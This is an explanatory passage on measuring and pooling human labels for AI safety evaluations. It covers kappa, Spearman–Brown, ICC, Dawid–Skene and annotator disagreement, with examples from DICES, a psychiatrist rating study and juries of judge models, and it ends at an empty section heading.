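Suppose half the replies in a test set are unsafe. Each labeler is right 80% of the time, on safe and unsafe replies alike, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two labelers agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree on 68% of replies. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

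Adding a third labeler does not raise this figure. Three labelers form three pairs, each with an expected kappa of 0.36, so the average is still 0.36. Five labelers form ten pairs, with the same average. Kappa, as used here, measures how well one labeler matches another, and adding labelers does not make any of them better at the task.

More labelers do make the estimate of kappa more precise. With 100 replies, its standard error in this example is about 0.09 with two labelers, 0.07 with three and 0.05 with five. The estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.18 to 0.54 with two labelers, but would usually fall between 0.27 and 0.45 with five. Extra labelers also protect against an unusual pair, like the author and the first clinician in the medical study described earlier.

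Adding labelers also improves the pooled label. Single-labeler reliability is how well one labeler's answers would match those of another from the same pool, and panel reliability is how well one panel's pooled answers would match those of another panel of the same size. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula connecting the two, originally to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes when it has more questions.

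The derivation treats each label as a number, the sum of a part that depends on the item and an error that differs from labeler to labeler. If the total variance of single labels is set to 1 and r is the share that comes from real differences between items, the errors have variance 1 − r. Two people who label the same item share only the item part, so the correlation between their labels is r, the single-labeler reliability.

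Now average the labels of k people. The item part is the same in every label, so its variance stays at r. The errors are independent, so averaging cuts their variance to (1 − r)/k. The share of the average's variance that comes from real differences between items is therefore

panel reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.36, the average of three labels has a reliability of 1.08/1.72 = 0.63, and the average of five has 1.80/2.44 = 0.74. Each additional label adds less, and the average of ten reaches only 0.85.

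Rearranging the formula gives the number of labelers needed for a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

A team that wanted 0.80 in this example would need 7.1 labelers, which rounds up to eight. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing by language models, used this calculation with a target of 0.75. Single ratings of creativity had a reliability of 0.39 in an earlier collection of human drawings, so the formula gives five labelers. But the benchmark's own pilot covered only 30 drawings, and planning for the uncertainty in its estimate of r raised the number to 12. A small pilot can cost much more than it saves, because the team has to add labelers in case r is low.

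### Single and average versions of the ICC

The intraclass correlation has separate versions for one labeler and for a panel. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out a common model, in which a random sample of raters all score the same items. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a rater effect such as strictness, and a residual. For absolute agreement, the two versions are

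ICC(2,1) = item variance / (item variance + labeler variance + residual variance)

ICC(2,k) = item variance / (item variance + (labeler variance + residual variance)/k)

In ICC(2,k), the "2" identifies the model and k is the number of labels in each average. Averaging divides the unwanted variance by k, as in the derivation above, so putting ICC(2,1) into the Spearman–Brown formula gives ICC(2,k). *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* explains that a related version, ICC(3,1), treats labelers as fixed. If a paper reports "an ICC of 0.74" without saying which version, readers can't tell whether individual labelers agreed well or whether the figure came from averaging several mediocre labels.

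Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that research on language has largely overlooked this distinction. Many teams use averaged or otherwise pooled labels but report the reliability of single ones, which understates how reproducible their data are. Wong and Paritosh define k-rater reliability as the chance-adjusted agreement between repeated sets of pooled ratings. It covers any type of label and any pooling method, and ICC(k) is the version for averages of numerical ratings.

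Wong and Paritosh tested whether averaging makes ratings more reliable. They used WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated the similarity of the words in each of 353 pairs. Researchers who use the benchmark rely only on the average ratings. Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared them. Single ratings from the two sets had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.574, which many readers would consider too low for a benchmark. Averages of 13 ratings had an alpha of 0.940. Using only two ratings per pair, the Spearman–Brown formula closely predicted how reliability rose with the number of ratings averaged.

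The reliability of a majority vote is harder to predict, because the formula applies to averages. Wong and Paritosh knew of no coefficient that would derive it from the reliability of single labels. For the 80% labelers in the example, it can be calculated from their accuracy. Two majority votes of three labelers each have a kappa of 0.63, and two of five labelers each have a kappa of 0.78. The kappa for five is higher than the 0.74 for averages, because rounding a 4–1 or 3–2 split to the majority's answer discards some of the noise. Real labelers' accuracy is unknown, so a team would have to collect enough labels to form two separate panels and compare their votes. For panels of three, six labels per item on a modest sample would be enough.

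A panel can be highly reliable even when its rubric is vague, so Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both single-labeler and panel reliability. The first shows how well the instructions work, and the second shows how reproducible the final labels are. Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026), in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, reported both for three dental professionals who rated 132 chatbot answers. Even the three-person averages had poor reliability for clinical accuracy and overall quality. If "poor" means below 0.5, as it usually does for an ICC, a single rater's reliability is below 0.25 by the formula. Ispir and colleagues point out that averaging can make a panel's estimate more stable without removing the underlying disagreement.

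Improving the instructions may be cheaper than hiring more people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled texts from 14 political science studies themselves and compared their labels with those of 13 language models. For one study, they rewrote a vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Achieving the same gain by adding labelers would take a panel of five, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same texts a second time, but a team that starts with low agreement should try rewriting its rubric before it pays for four more labels per item.

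### How the panel changes a judge model's score

The size of the panel also affects how good a judge model appears to be. With balanced labels and independent errors, a judge with accuracy a and reference labels with accuracy b have an expected kappa of (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Even a perfect judge (a = 1) has an expected kappa of only 2b − 1.

The majority of three labelers is right when all three are right (probability 0.512) or exactly two are (0.384), for a total of 89.6%. The same calculation for five labelers gives 94.2%.

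| | One labeler | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reference labels | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Kappa between two such sets of labels | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Kappa of a perfect judge | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Kappa of a judge that is right 80% of the time | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Kappas measured against panels of different sizes are not comparable. The perfect judge gives the same labels in all three columns, but on the Landis and Koch scale its agreement with people would rise from "moderate" to "substantial" to "almost perfect". If one paper reports a kappa of 0.60 against single labelers and another reports 0.79 against majorities of three, their judges could be equally good.

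The table assumes that every reply is equally hard to judge, which is rarely true of real texts. In the seven studies where Nakamura and colleagues agreed with one another most, the models' average agreement with one coder was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed, but 0.66 where those two split. Voting removes fewer errors when they are concentrated in hard texts, so a larger panel would probably raise a judge's kappa by less than the table suggests.

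The last row of the table shows how a judge that is only as accurate as one labeler can look better than the labelers. If each is right 80% of the time, the judge has a kappa of 0.36 against one labeler, the same as two labelers have with each other, but 0.53 against a majority of five. A researcher who compared this 0.53 with the 0.36 among the labelers could wrongly conclude that the judge had outperformed them. Even a judge that is right only 70% of the time would have a kappa of 0.35 against the majority of five.

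In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts scored a drug discovery assistant's output on 30 questions. The best judge model agreed with the experts' majority vote more than the experts agreed with each other on average. Granqvist and colleagues rightly warn that this comparison "is not symmetric", because the vote removes some of the noise in individual experts' scores.

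A fair comparison scores the judge and the human labelers against the same kind of reference. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI systems, compared its judge with individual labelers on 90 replies, each labeled by two people. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and single labelers, and 0.76 between labelers. Both figures use one person's label as the reference, so the comparison is sound, but 90 replies are too few to show whether the 0.05 gap is real.

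Another option is to compare each labeler with a panel of other people, and the judge with the same panel. The labeler's own vote has to be left out, because otherwise the labeler is partly being compared with themselves. In the example, a labeler has a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of three other people, but 0.68 with the majority of a panel of three that includes them.

Teams can also estimate the highest score a judge could get. In the example, this ceiling is the square root of the reference labels' reliability, which gives √0.36 = 0.60 for one labeler and √0.63 = 0.79 for a majority of three. A judge with a kappa of 0.58 against single labelers would look mediocre but be nearly perfect. The estimate assumes that the labelers' errors are independent, and it can mislead badly if they are not.

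### Majority voting, adjudication and Dawid–Skene

Majority voting is the simplest way to combine labels. With two categories and an odd number of labelers, there is always a winner. With three or more categories there can be ties, and the rule for breaking them affects the results, so a paper should state which rule it used. Granqvist and colleagues gave tied items the lowest of the tied scores, which makes the reference labels stricter. Snow and colleagues broke ties at random, which adds noise.

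Adjudication saves labels by using a third person only when the first two disagree. In the example, the first two labelers agree on 68% of replies, so an adjudicator labels the other 32%. If the adjudicator is also independent and right 80% of the time, the final labels are right 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.80 = 89.6% of the time. This matches the accuracy of a majority of three, because a third vote can only change the result when the first two disagree, but it takes an average of 2.32 labels per item instead of three.

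A team can also use a more skilled person as the adjudicator. One who is right 95% of the time would raise the accuracy of the final labels to 94.4%, about the same as a majority of five ordinary labelers. This uses a scarce expert's time efficiently, because the expert sees only the third of replies on which the first two labelers disagree. But nobody reviews the 4% of replies on which the first two make the same mistake. The expert could check a random sample of the agreed labels to estimate how common such mistakes are.

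Both methods treat the first labelers as equally good. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method that estimates how accurate each labeler is, even when nobody knows the true labels. It works as follows for safe and unsafe replies:

1. Start with a provisional label for each reply, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as true, and estimate how common unsafe replies are. For each labeler, estimate how often they say "unsafe" when a reply is unsafe, and how often they say it when a reply is safe.
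3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each reply is unsafe, given who said what. A "safe" from someone who rarely misses unsafe replies counts for more than a "safe" from someone who often does.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the results stop changing.

Suppose half the replies are unsafe, and the method has found that one labeler is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first says a reply is unsafe and the other two say it is safe. The first label multiplies the odds that the reply is unsafe by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each of the other two divides the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds are therefore 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or an 80% probability, even though the labelers voted 2–1 that the reply was safe.

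A simple vote among these three people would be right only 79% of the time, which is worse than using the best labeler alone. This supports part of the argument for a single expert, that giving less skilled colleagues an equal vote can make the labels worse. Weighting the votes avoids the problem if the team can tell who the better labelers are.

Snow and colleagues used a version of this method that learned each worker's error rates from a small set of expert labels, which made the repeated estimation unnecessary. Compared with simple voting, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on judging the order of events. Workers varied widely in accuracy, and a small number of them did much of the labeling, so identifying one careless but prolific worker could improve many labels.

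Without expert labels, the Dawid–Skene method needs at least three labelers. With two labelers and two categories, it has five unknowns: how common unsafe replies are, and two error rates per labeler. The table of the two labelers' answers supplies only three independent numbers. With three labelers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is just enough if all three have labeled plenty of items. The method also needs a record of who gave each label. Many datasets lack one because teams commonly combine the labels before releasing their data, as *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* notes.

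### Why agreement comes before discussion

Researchers have to calculate agreement from the labels people gave independently, before any discussion or adjudication. If two people guess at random and then discuss each item until they agree, their final labels will have a kappa of 1 only because they resolved every disagreement.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents before answering, reports annotator agreement well. Two trained annotators coded each paper independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. The survey reports 89.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.867 on its main category, both calculated before the disagreements were settled. For 15 free-text fields, kappa was 1.00 because the two annotators had agreed on the wording, and the survey says that this is not an independent estimate of reliability. The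 individual labels are public, so readers can recalculate the agreement.

People who discuss hard cases during labeling often arrive at shared rules that they never write into the rubric. Their agreement rises, but a new panel with the same rubric would not reproduce it. Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussing difficult texts for this reason, since the language models they were comparing themselves with could use only the written instructions. They acknowledge that trained coders would probably have agreed more. Discussion is still useful for finding gaps in a rubric, as long as the team writes down what it decides and measures agreement again on new items.

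### When voting does not help

The calculations so far assume that labelers do better than chance. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which uses the majority vote of three people as the correct answer for election-related posts, likewise describes voting as effective if the annotators are "reasonably reliable". Labelers have to do better than chance on each kind of item, and an average over the whole set can hide exceptions. Suppose labelers are right 80% of the time overall, but each has only a 40% chance of noticing a subtle error in medical advice. A majority of three will notice it 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. Voting makes the labels worse for these items, which may be the ones that matter most in a safety evaluation.

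A team could instead flag a reply if any of the five labelers objects to it. This would catch 92% of the subtle errors. But if each labeler also objects to 5% of harmless replies, the panel would flag 23% of them. That may be acceptable if an expert then checks the flagged replies, but without that check, the flags would greatly exaggerate the rate of unsafe replies.

Labelers' errors also have to be independent. Suppose one reply in ten misleads every labeler, perhaps because it confidently states a falsehood, and half of these misleading replies are safe and half are unsafe. On the remaining replies, labelers err independently, at a rate that keeps each labeler's overall accuracy at 80%.

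| | All errors independent | One reply in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one labeler | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa between two labelers | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Kappa between two majorities of five | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Kappa of a perfect judge against a majority of five | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The shared errors make the labels look more reliable while making the panel less accurate. Two panels of five would agree almost perfectly, yet 11% of their labels would be wrong. No panel, however large, could be right more than 90% of the time. A perfect judge would also seem worse than a human labeler, because its kappa with a single labeler would still be 0.60, below the 0.64 between two labelers.

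The Dawid–Skene method can't correct this either. It estimates accuracy from how well labelers match the consensus, so when most labelers share a mistake, it would rate them above anyone who got the answer right. Detecting shared errors takes outside evidence, such as an expert's check of unanimous labels or a test of whether the instructions in a reply work. Judge models have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judge models carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

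The most basic assumption is that each item has a correct answer. In the drug discovery study, the experts also scored whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope. One expert marked 1 of 30 outputs as falling short, while another marked 13. Granqvist and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different readings of the rubric, and note that the more permissive readings dominated the majority vote. The stricter experts were consistently applying a different standard, so their labels were not random errors that a larger panel would average out. The vote therefore decided which standard to use, a question the experts had not been asked to vote on.

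## The case for many labelers and for keeping their disagreement

Some researchers argue that people often disagree about safety for good reasons, so a majority vote discards part of what an evaluation should measure. Suppose 20 people label two chatbot replies. One objects to the first and nine object to the second. The majority marks both safe, so a developer would see no change in the score if a new model gave more replies like the second.

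These researchers would keep the whole distribution of labels, which in this example preserves the difference between 5% and 45%. That takes many labelers per item. If 45% of people object to a reply, about one in six three-person panels will contain nobody who objects.

### The DICES dataset

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels per item than usual to study how people's judgments of chatbot safety differ. The most heavily labeled part of the dataset has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team recruited 123 labelers in the United States from several age and racial groups, and every labeler rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. Any "yes" made the labeler's overall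 label "unsafe".

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 labelers whose work looked careless, for example because they had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The other 104 chose "unsafe" 33% of the time and "safe" just over 60%, and were otherwise unsure.

Each conversation also has a label from a trust-and-safety expert, and a pool of five experts checked these labels. The crowd's majority differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have noticed violations that the crowd missed. Even so, taking the majority vote hides any crowd members who agreed with the expert.

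*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how safety ratings can differ between racial groups. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 labelers, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White labelers, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black labelers.

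The next table shows how likely a panel's majority is to call the reply unsafe if the panel is drawn from a large population with one of these two rates.

| Size of panel | Members object at a rate of 36% | Members object at a rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 70% |
| 3 | 30% | 78% |
| 9 | 19% | 90% |

In this example, panels from different populations move further apart as they grow. If every labeler were trying to identify the same fact and was usually right, larger panels would agree more. A larger panel makes the result more predictable, but the result still depends on which population the panel came from. The example was hand-picked, so gaps this large may not be typical.

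To look for general patterns, Homan and colleagues combined the 350 conversations with 990 others labeled by people in India and the United States. The combined data came from 252 labelers. Their model accounted for differences in how strict labelers were and how risky conversations were. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White labelers to report a problem, while the odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were about half those for a White man. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran and Homan (2023) developed a general method for finding groups that systematically disagree with others, and found such groups in both chatbot safety labels and judgments of offensive social media posts.

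Demographic groups are a poor guide to individuals. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) measured how closely the ratings of each of 112 DICES labelers correlated with those of GPT-4, an older language model. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all labelers, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the ten groups defined by race and gender, so labelers of the same race and gender often varied about as much as the whole pool. A panel with one person from each group would look diverse but could easily misrepresent every group. GPT-4's predictions of which racial group would find a conversation more unsafe were also close to useless, so it was no substitute for asking people.

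### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using experts avoids such differences. The test was in mental health, where bad advice from a chatbot can contribute to a death. The labelers were three certified, US-trained psychiatrists. Expert A specialised in children and adolescents and had 4 years of clinical experience, Expert B specialised in adults and had 13, and Expert C worked in both fields and had 8. All three shared a biopsychosocial approach, and only C also listed a cultural orientation.

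The psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to messages the researchers had written about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales and practising together. Each then scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

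| Factor | ICC(2,1), one expert | ICC(2,k), average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
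| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The reliability of a single expert was below 0.40 on every factor, a level Jafari and colleagues classify as poor. Averaging the three experts' scores raised it to between 0.223 and 0.556. Some of these figures may be low because the replies were so alike. For example, the experts' mean scores for severity of harm ranged from 3.94 to 4.73, on a scale where 5 means no foreseeable harm.

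The experts also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. For replies about suicide and about hallucinations, an expert's score was on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three experts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but modest, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

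### What a negative alpha means

Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the replies. It is negative when D_o is larger than D_e. The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries therefore means that the experts disagreed about 20% more than expected from shuffled scores.

A steady gap between labelers is enough to produce this result. If two experts give every reply a 4 and a third gives every reply a 2, two of the three pairs of experts (66.7%) disagree on each reply. Shuffling the ratings across replies would give some replies three 4s and others two or three 2s, and only 44.4% of pairs would disagree. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.667/0.444 = −0.50.

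The real scores for boundaries showed a milder version of this. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while A used 3, 4 and 5 and averaged 3.82. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as one expert scoring high when the others scored low. That is true of the experts' overall levels, but they did not rank the replies in opposite orders, which would have made the ICC negative too. Like any difference in strictness, the gap matters most when a model has to meet a fixed standard.

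### What the psychiatrists said

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the ratings were complete. Expert A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that were safe but of limited help. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a cold reply may close the chat and not try again. Expert C emphasised that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has no information about who is reading.

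These views led to different standards for boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different but defensible clinical frameworks, and that averaging produces a standard nobody holds. If A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive, and neither expert believes that about the reply.

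Jafari argues that adding experts would not help. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll suggests that the disagreement was not limited to three people, but a split vote does not show why people disagree.

The interviews are persuasive on boundaries, because C's stated rule would explain C's scores. But unclear wording in the rubric may have caused some of the disagreement. A 2 was for replies that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 3 was for replies with a partial disclaimer. A reply with no disclaimer that did not overstep fits neither description, so the experts had to decide for themselves how to score it.

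The evidence for a consistent philosophy behind all of C's scores is weaker. C was the strictest expert on boundaries but the most lenient on harm. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did, but a high score in their rubric means less harm. The experts also rated each reply only once, so the study could not measure how often they would have changed their own scores.

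### When more than one label is defensible

A single labeler may also find two labels reasonable, for example because a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It argues that forcing labelers to choose one label, as most evaluations do, can lead a team to select the wrong judge model.

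Here is how that could happen with one comment. The figures for people are shares of labelers, and the figures for the judge models are shares of repeated runs.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Picks "toxic" if forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge X | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
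| Judge Y | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge X agrees exactly with people on which labels are reasonable for the comment. But when both labels seem reasonable and only one can be chosen, people pick "not toxic" and X picks "toxic", so X's majority answer conflicts with theirs. Judge Y never treats both labels as reasonable, yet its forced choices match people's perfectly, so a team comparing forced choices would select Y. If the team then used Y to hide every comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, this one would stay up, whereas X would have hidden it.

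Better statistics can't fully repair forced-choice data. The people and Judge Y, for example, make identical forced choices even though their underlying views differ. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how labelers choose, those views can be recovered from forced choices only if the task tells labelers what to do when several labels seem reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option can do this if the instructions reserve it for cases where both "yes" and "no" are defensible.

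Where that isn't practical, they recommend asking each labeler for a "response set", which is every label the labeler considers reasonable. The team then calculates the share of people who accept each label, does the same for the judge, and averages the squared differences over all items. In the example, 60% of people accept "toxic" and 70% accept "not toxic". Judge X matches both figures, so its error is zero. Judge Y has 30% and 70%, so its error is (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.09, and the team would correctly choose X.

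Guerdan and colleagues tested the approach on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges selected with standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Among eight judge models rating toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last under forced choice, but Mistral Small was the best when measured against response sets.

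Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because they had only people's forced choices. They tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who picked one label would also have accepted the other, basing the range on the judge models, which answered in both formats. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how much damage forced choice could do, and the effect with real labelers may be smaller.

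Teams that already have forced-choice labels do not need to start over. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If a team can't collect any new labels, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's distribution of answers with the human distribution, rather than comparing majority labels.

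### A defect or a fact about safety?

Developers of safety benchmarks disagree about what low agreement means. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026. One, a specialist in evaluation methods, said a valid benchmark must be reliable and wanted the field to work harder on reliability. Another, who had built a mental-health benchmark, used training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labeling to bring the expert labelers into agreement. A third said safety is subjective and a benchmark should cover the whole range of views instead of enforcing one.

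Five people, mostly from the researchers' own professional networks, can't show how common each view is. But the choice between these views affects which items end up in a benchmark. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels, often by using a minimum level of agreement to exclude borderline cases. Excluding those cases makes a benchmark more reliable, but they are the ones on which a model's behavior is most likely to be controversial.

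Supporters of voting can respond that labelers often disagree because the instructions are vague or because they are tired or poorly trained, and that keeping every label also keeps these mistakes. If 10% of labelers object to a reply, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the reply offends a minority or some labelers clicked the wrong button. Adding labelers would only make the 10% estimate more precise. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from noise in DICES.

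Supporters of voting also point out, correctly, that a developer eventually needs a single answer, such as whether to ship a model or block a reply. A majority vote is only one way to reach that answer, with the threshold set at 50%. A team that keeps the distribution of labels can choose a lower threshold for advice about overdoses than for rude jokes, and can change the rule later without collecting new labels.

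A team can also set a rule for each group, such as blocking any reply that at least half of one group objects to. Suppose a panel is 90% White and 10% Black, and its members object to the lynching-tree reply at the rates found in DICES. Only 39% of the panel would object, so a majority vote would pass the reply, but the group rule would block it. Such a rule needs a reasonable number of people in every group, because a team that checks many small groups will often find one that objects by chance.

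Jafari and colleagues suggest sending the most contested cases to a person for review. This is sensible even when the cause of the disagreement is unknown, because confusing replies and divisive ones both deserve a second look.

### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

The most direct test is to show labelers some of the same items again after a few weeks. Suppose two labelers disagree with each other on 30% of replies, and each changes their own answer on 10% of the repeated ones. A simple model can separate the two sources of disagreement. Each labeler has a settled view of every reply but sometimes slips and gives the opposite label, and both slip equally often. Let D be the rate at which they disagree with each other, d the rate at which each disagrees with themselves, and s the share of replies on which their settled views differ. Then

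D = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)d, so s = (D − d)/(1 − 2d)

Here s = 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the labelers' settled views differ on a quarter of the replies. If each labeler had changed 30% of their own answers, s would be zero and slips could explain all the disagreement. The estimate of s will be too high if labelers remember their first answers and repeat them.

A labeler who rates repeated items consistently may still have misunderstood the instructions. Rewriting the rubric can reveal this, because agreement should rise if the wording was to blame, as it did when Nakamura and colleagues clarified their codebook. But a new rubric can also raise agreement by imposing one side's view. If psychiatrists were required never to give more than a 2 to a reply without an explicit disclaimer, A and C would agree more often, but A would still think the rule was wrong.

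Splitting the question avoids this. Labelers could judge separately whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it is acceptable. If A and C agree on the first question but not the second, they have read the reply the same way but hold different standards. Response sets also help, because they distinguish two kinds of even split between "safe" and "unsafe": one where most labelers found both answers reasonable, and one where half were sure of one answer and half of the other. Better instructions might resolve the first kind, but they are less likely to change the minds of people who are sure.

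Labelers' reasons are also useful evidence. A team can collect independent labels with a short explanation for each, then show each labeler the others' explanations anonymously. Someone who overlooked a dangerous dose will usually change their label, while someone who thinks adults should be free to ask about doses probably won't. Some people may change their labels just to fit in, so a changed label does not prove that the first one was a mistake.

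People can invent reasons after the fact, so it is better to ask for them in advance. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical framework before they start. The team can then check whether each framework predicts that expert's labels on new items. Expert C's rule about disclaimers would be easy to test, because C should give high scores to replies with an explicit reminder and low scores to otherwise similar replies without one.

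The same test distinguishes a strict labeler from a careless one. C gave 92% of replies the same boundaries score, and Aroyo and colleagues removed labelers from DICES for behavior that looks much like this. If C's score rises when a reply contains the reminder, C is reading the replies and applying a standard. A labeler who clicks 2 without reading will give both versions the same score.

To test whether a demographic group differs from the others by more than chance, researchers can shuffle the demographic labels among the labelers thousands of times and count how often a random group of the same size stands out as much as the real one. Movva and colleagues used this method to test whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. None of the ten groups stood out, but the ranges produced by chance were so wide that the test could have missed meaningful differences.

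Teams should be careful about removing labelers merely because they disagree with everyone else. Homan and colleagues treated unusually high disagreement as one warning sign, but inspected each suspicious labeler's answers before excluding anyone. An automatic cutoff could remove a sincere minority and leave labels that overstate how much people agree. Checks on speed and on items with obvious answers are safer because a careful dissenter can pass them.

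## The case for panels of language models

Capturing the full range of human opinion takes many labels per item, and few teams can pay 20 people to read every reply. Judge models label replies faster and at far lower cost, but a single judge model has its own biases, such as favouring replies from its own family of models. Supporters of model panels, often called juries, argue that models from different developers have different biases, so a vote among them should remove many individual mistakes, as it does in a human panel.

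### A jury of small models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels of language models. At the time, most teams with an automated judge used one large model, typically OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with a jury of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In most of the experiments, each model judged whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question contained the known correct answer, and the jury took a majority vote. This table gives each judge's kappa with human labels on three sets of questions.

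| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Jury of three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at about an eighth of the price. Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three, and it did slightly better than the jury on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing GPT-4, and voting added little. GPT-4's result also depended on its instructions. When the team told it not to overthink the task, its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725, compared with 0.699 for the jury with the same instructions.

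Another test compared the judges' rankings of nine chatbots with a ranking based on public votes. The rank correlations imply that the jury ordered 4 of the 36 pairs differently from the public, and GPT-4 ordered 6 differently. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, although the public had ranked it fourth. Using judges from different developers is a sensible precaution against such favouritism, but the jury's advantage of two pairs is small.

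All these experiments compared a jury with a single judge model, using human labels as the standard. None tested whether a jury could replace a human panel, and none concerned safety.

### The alternative annotator test

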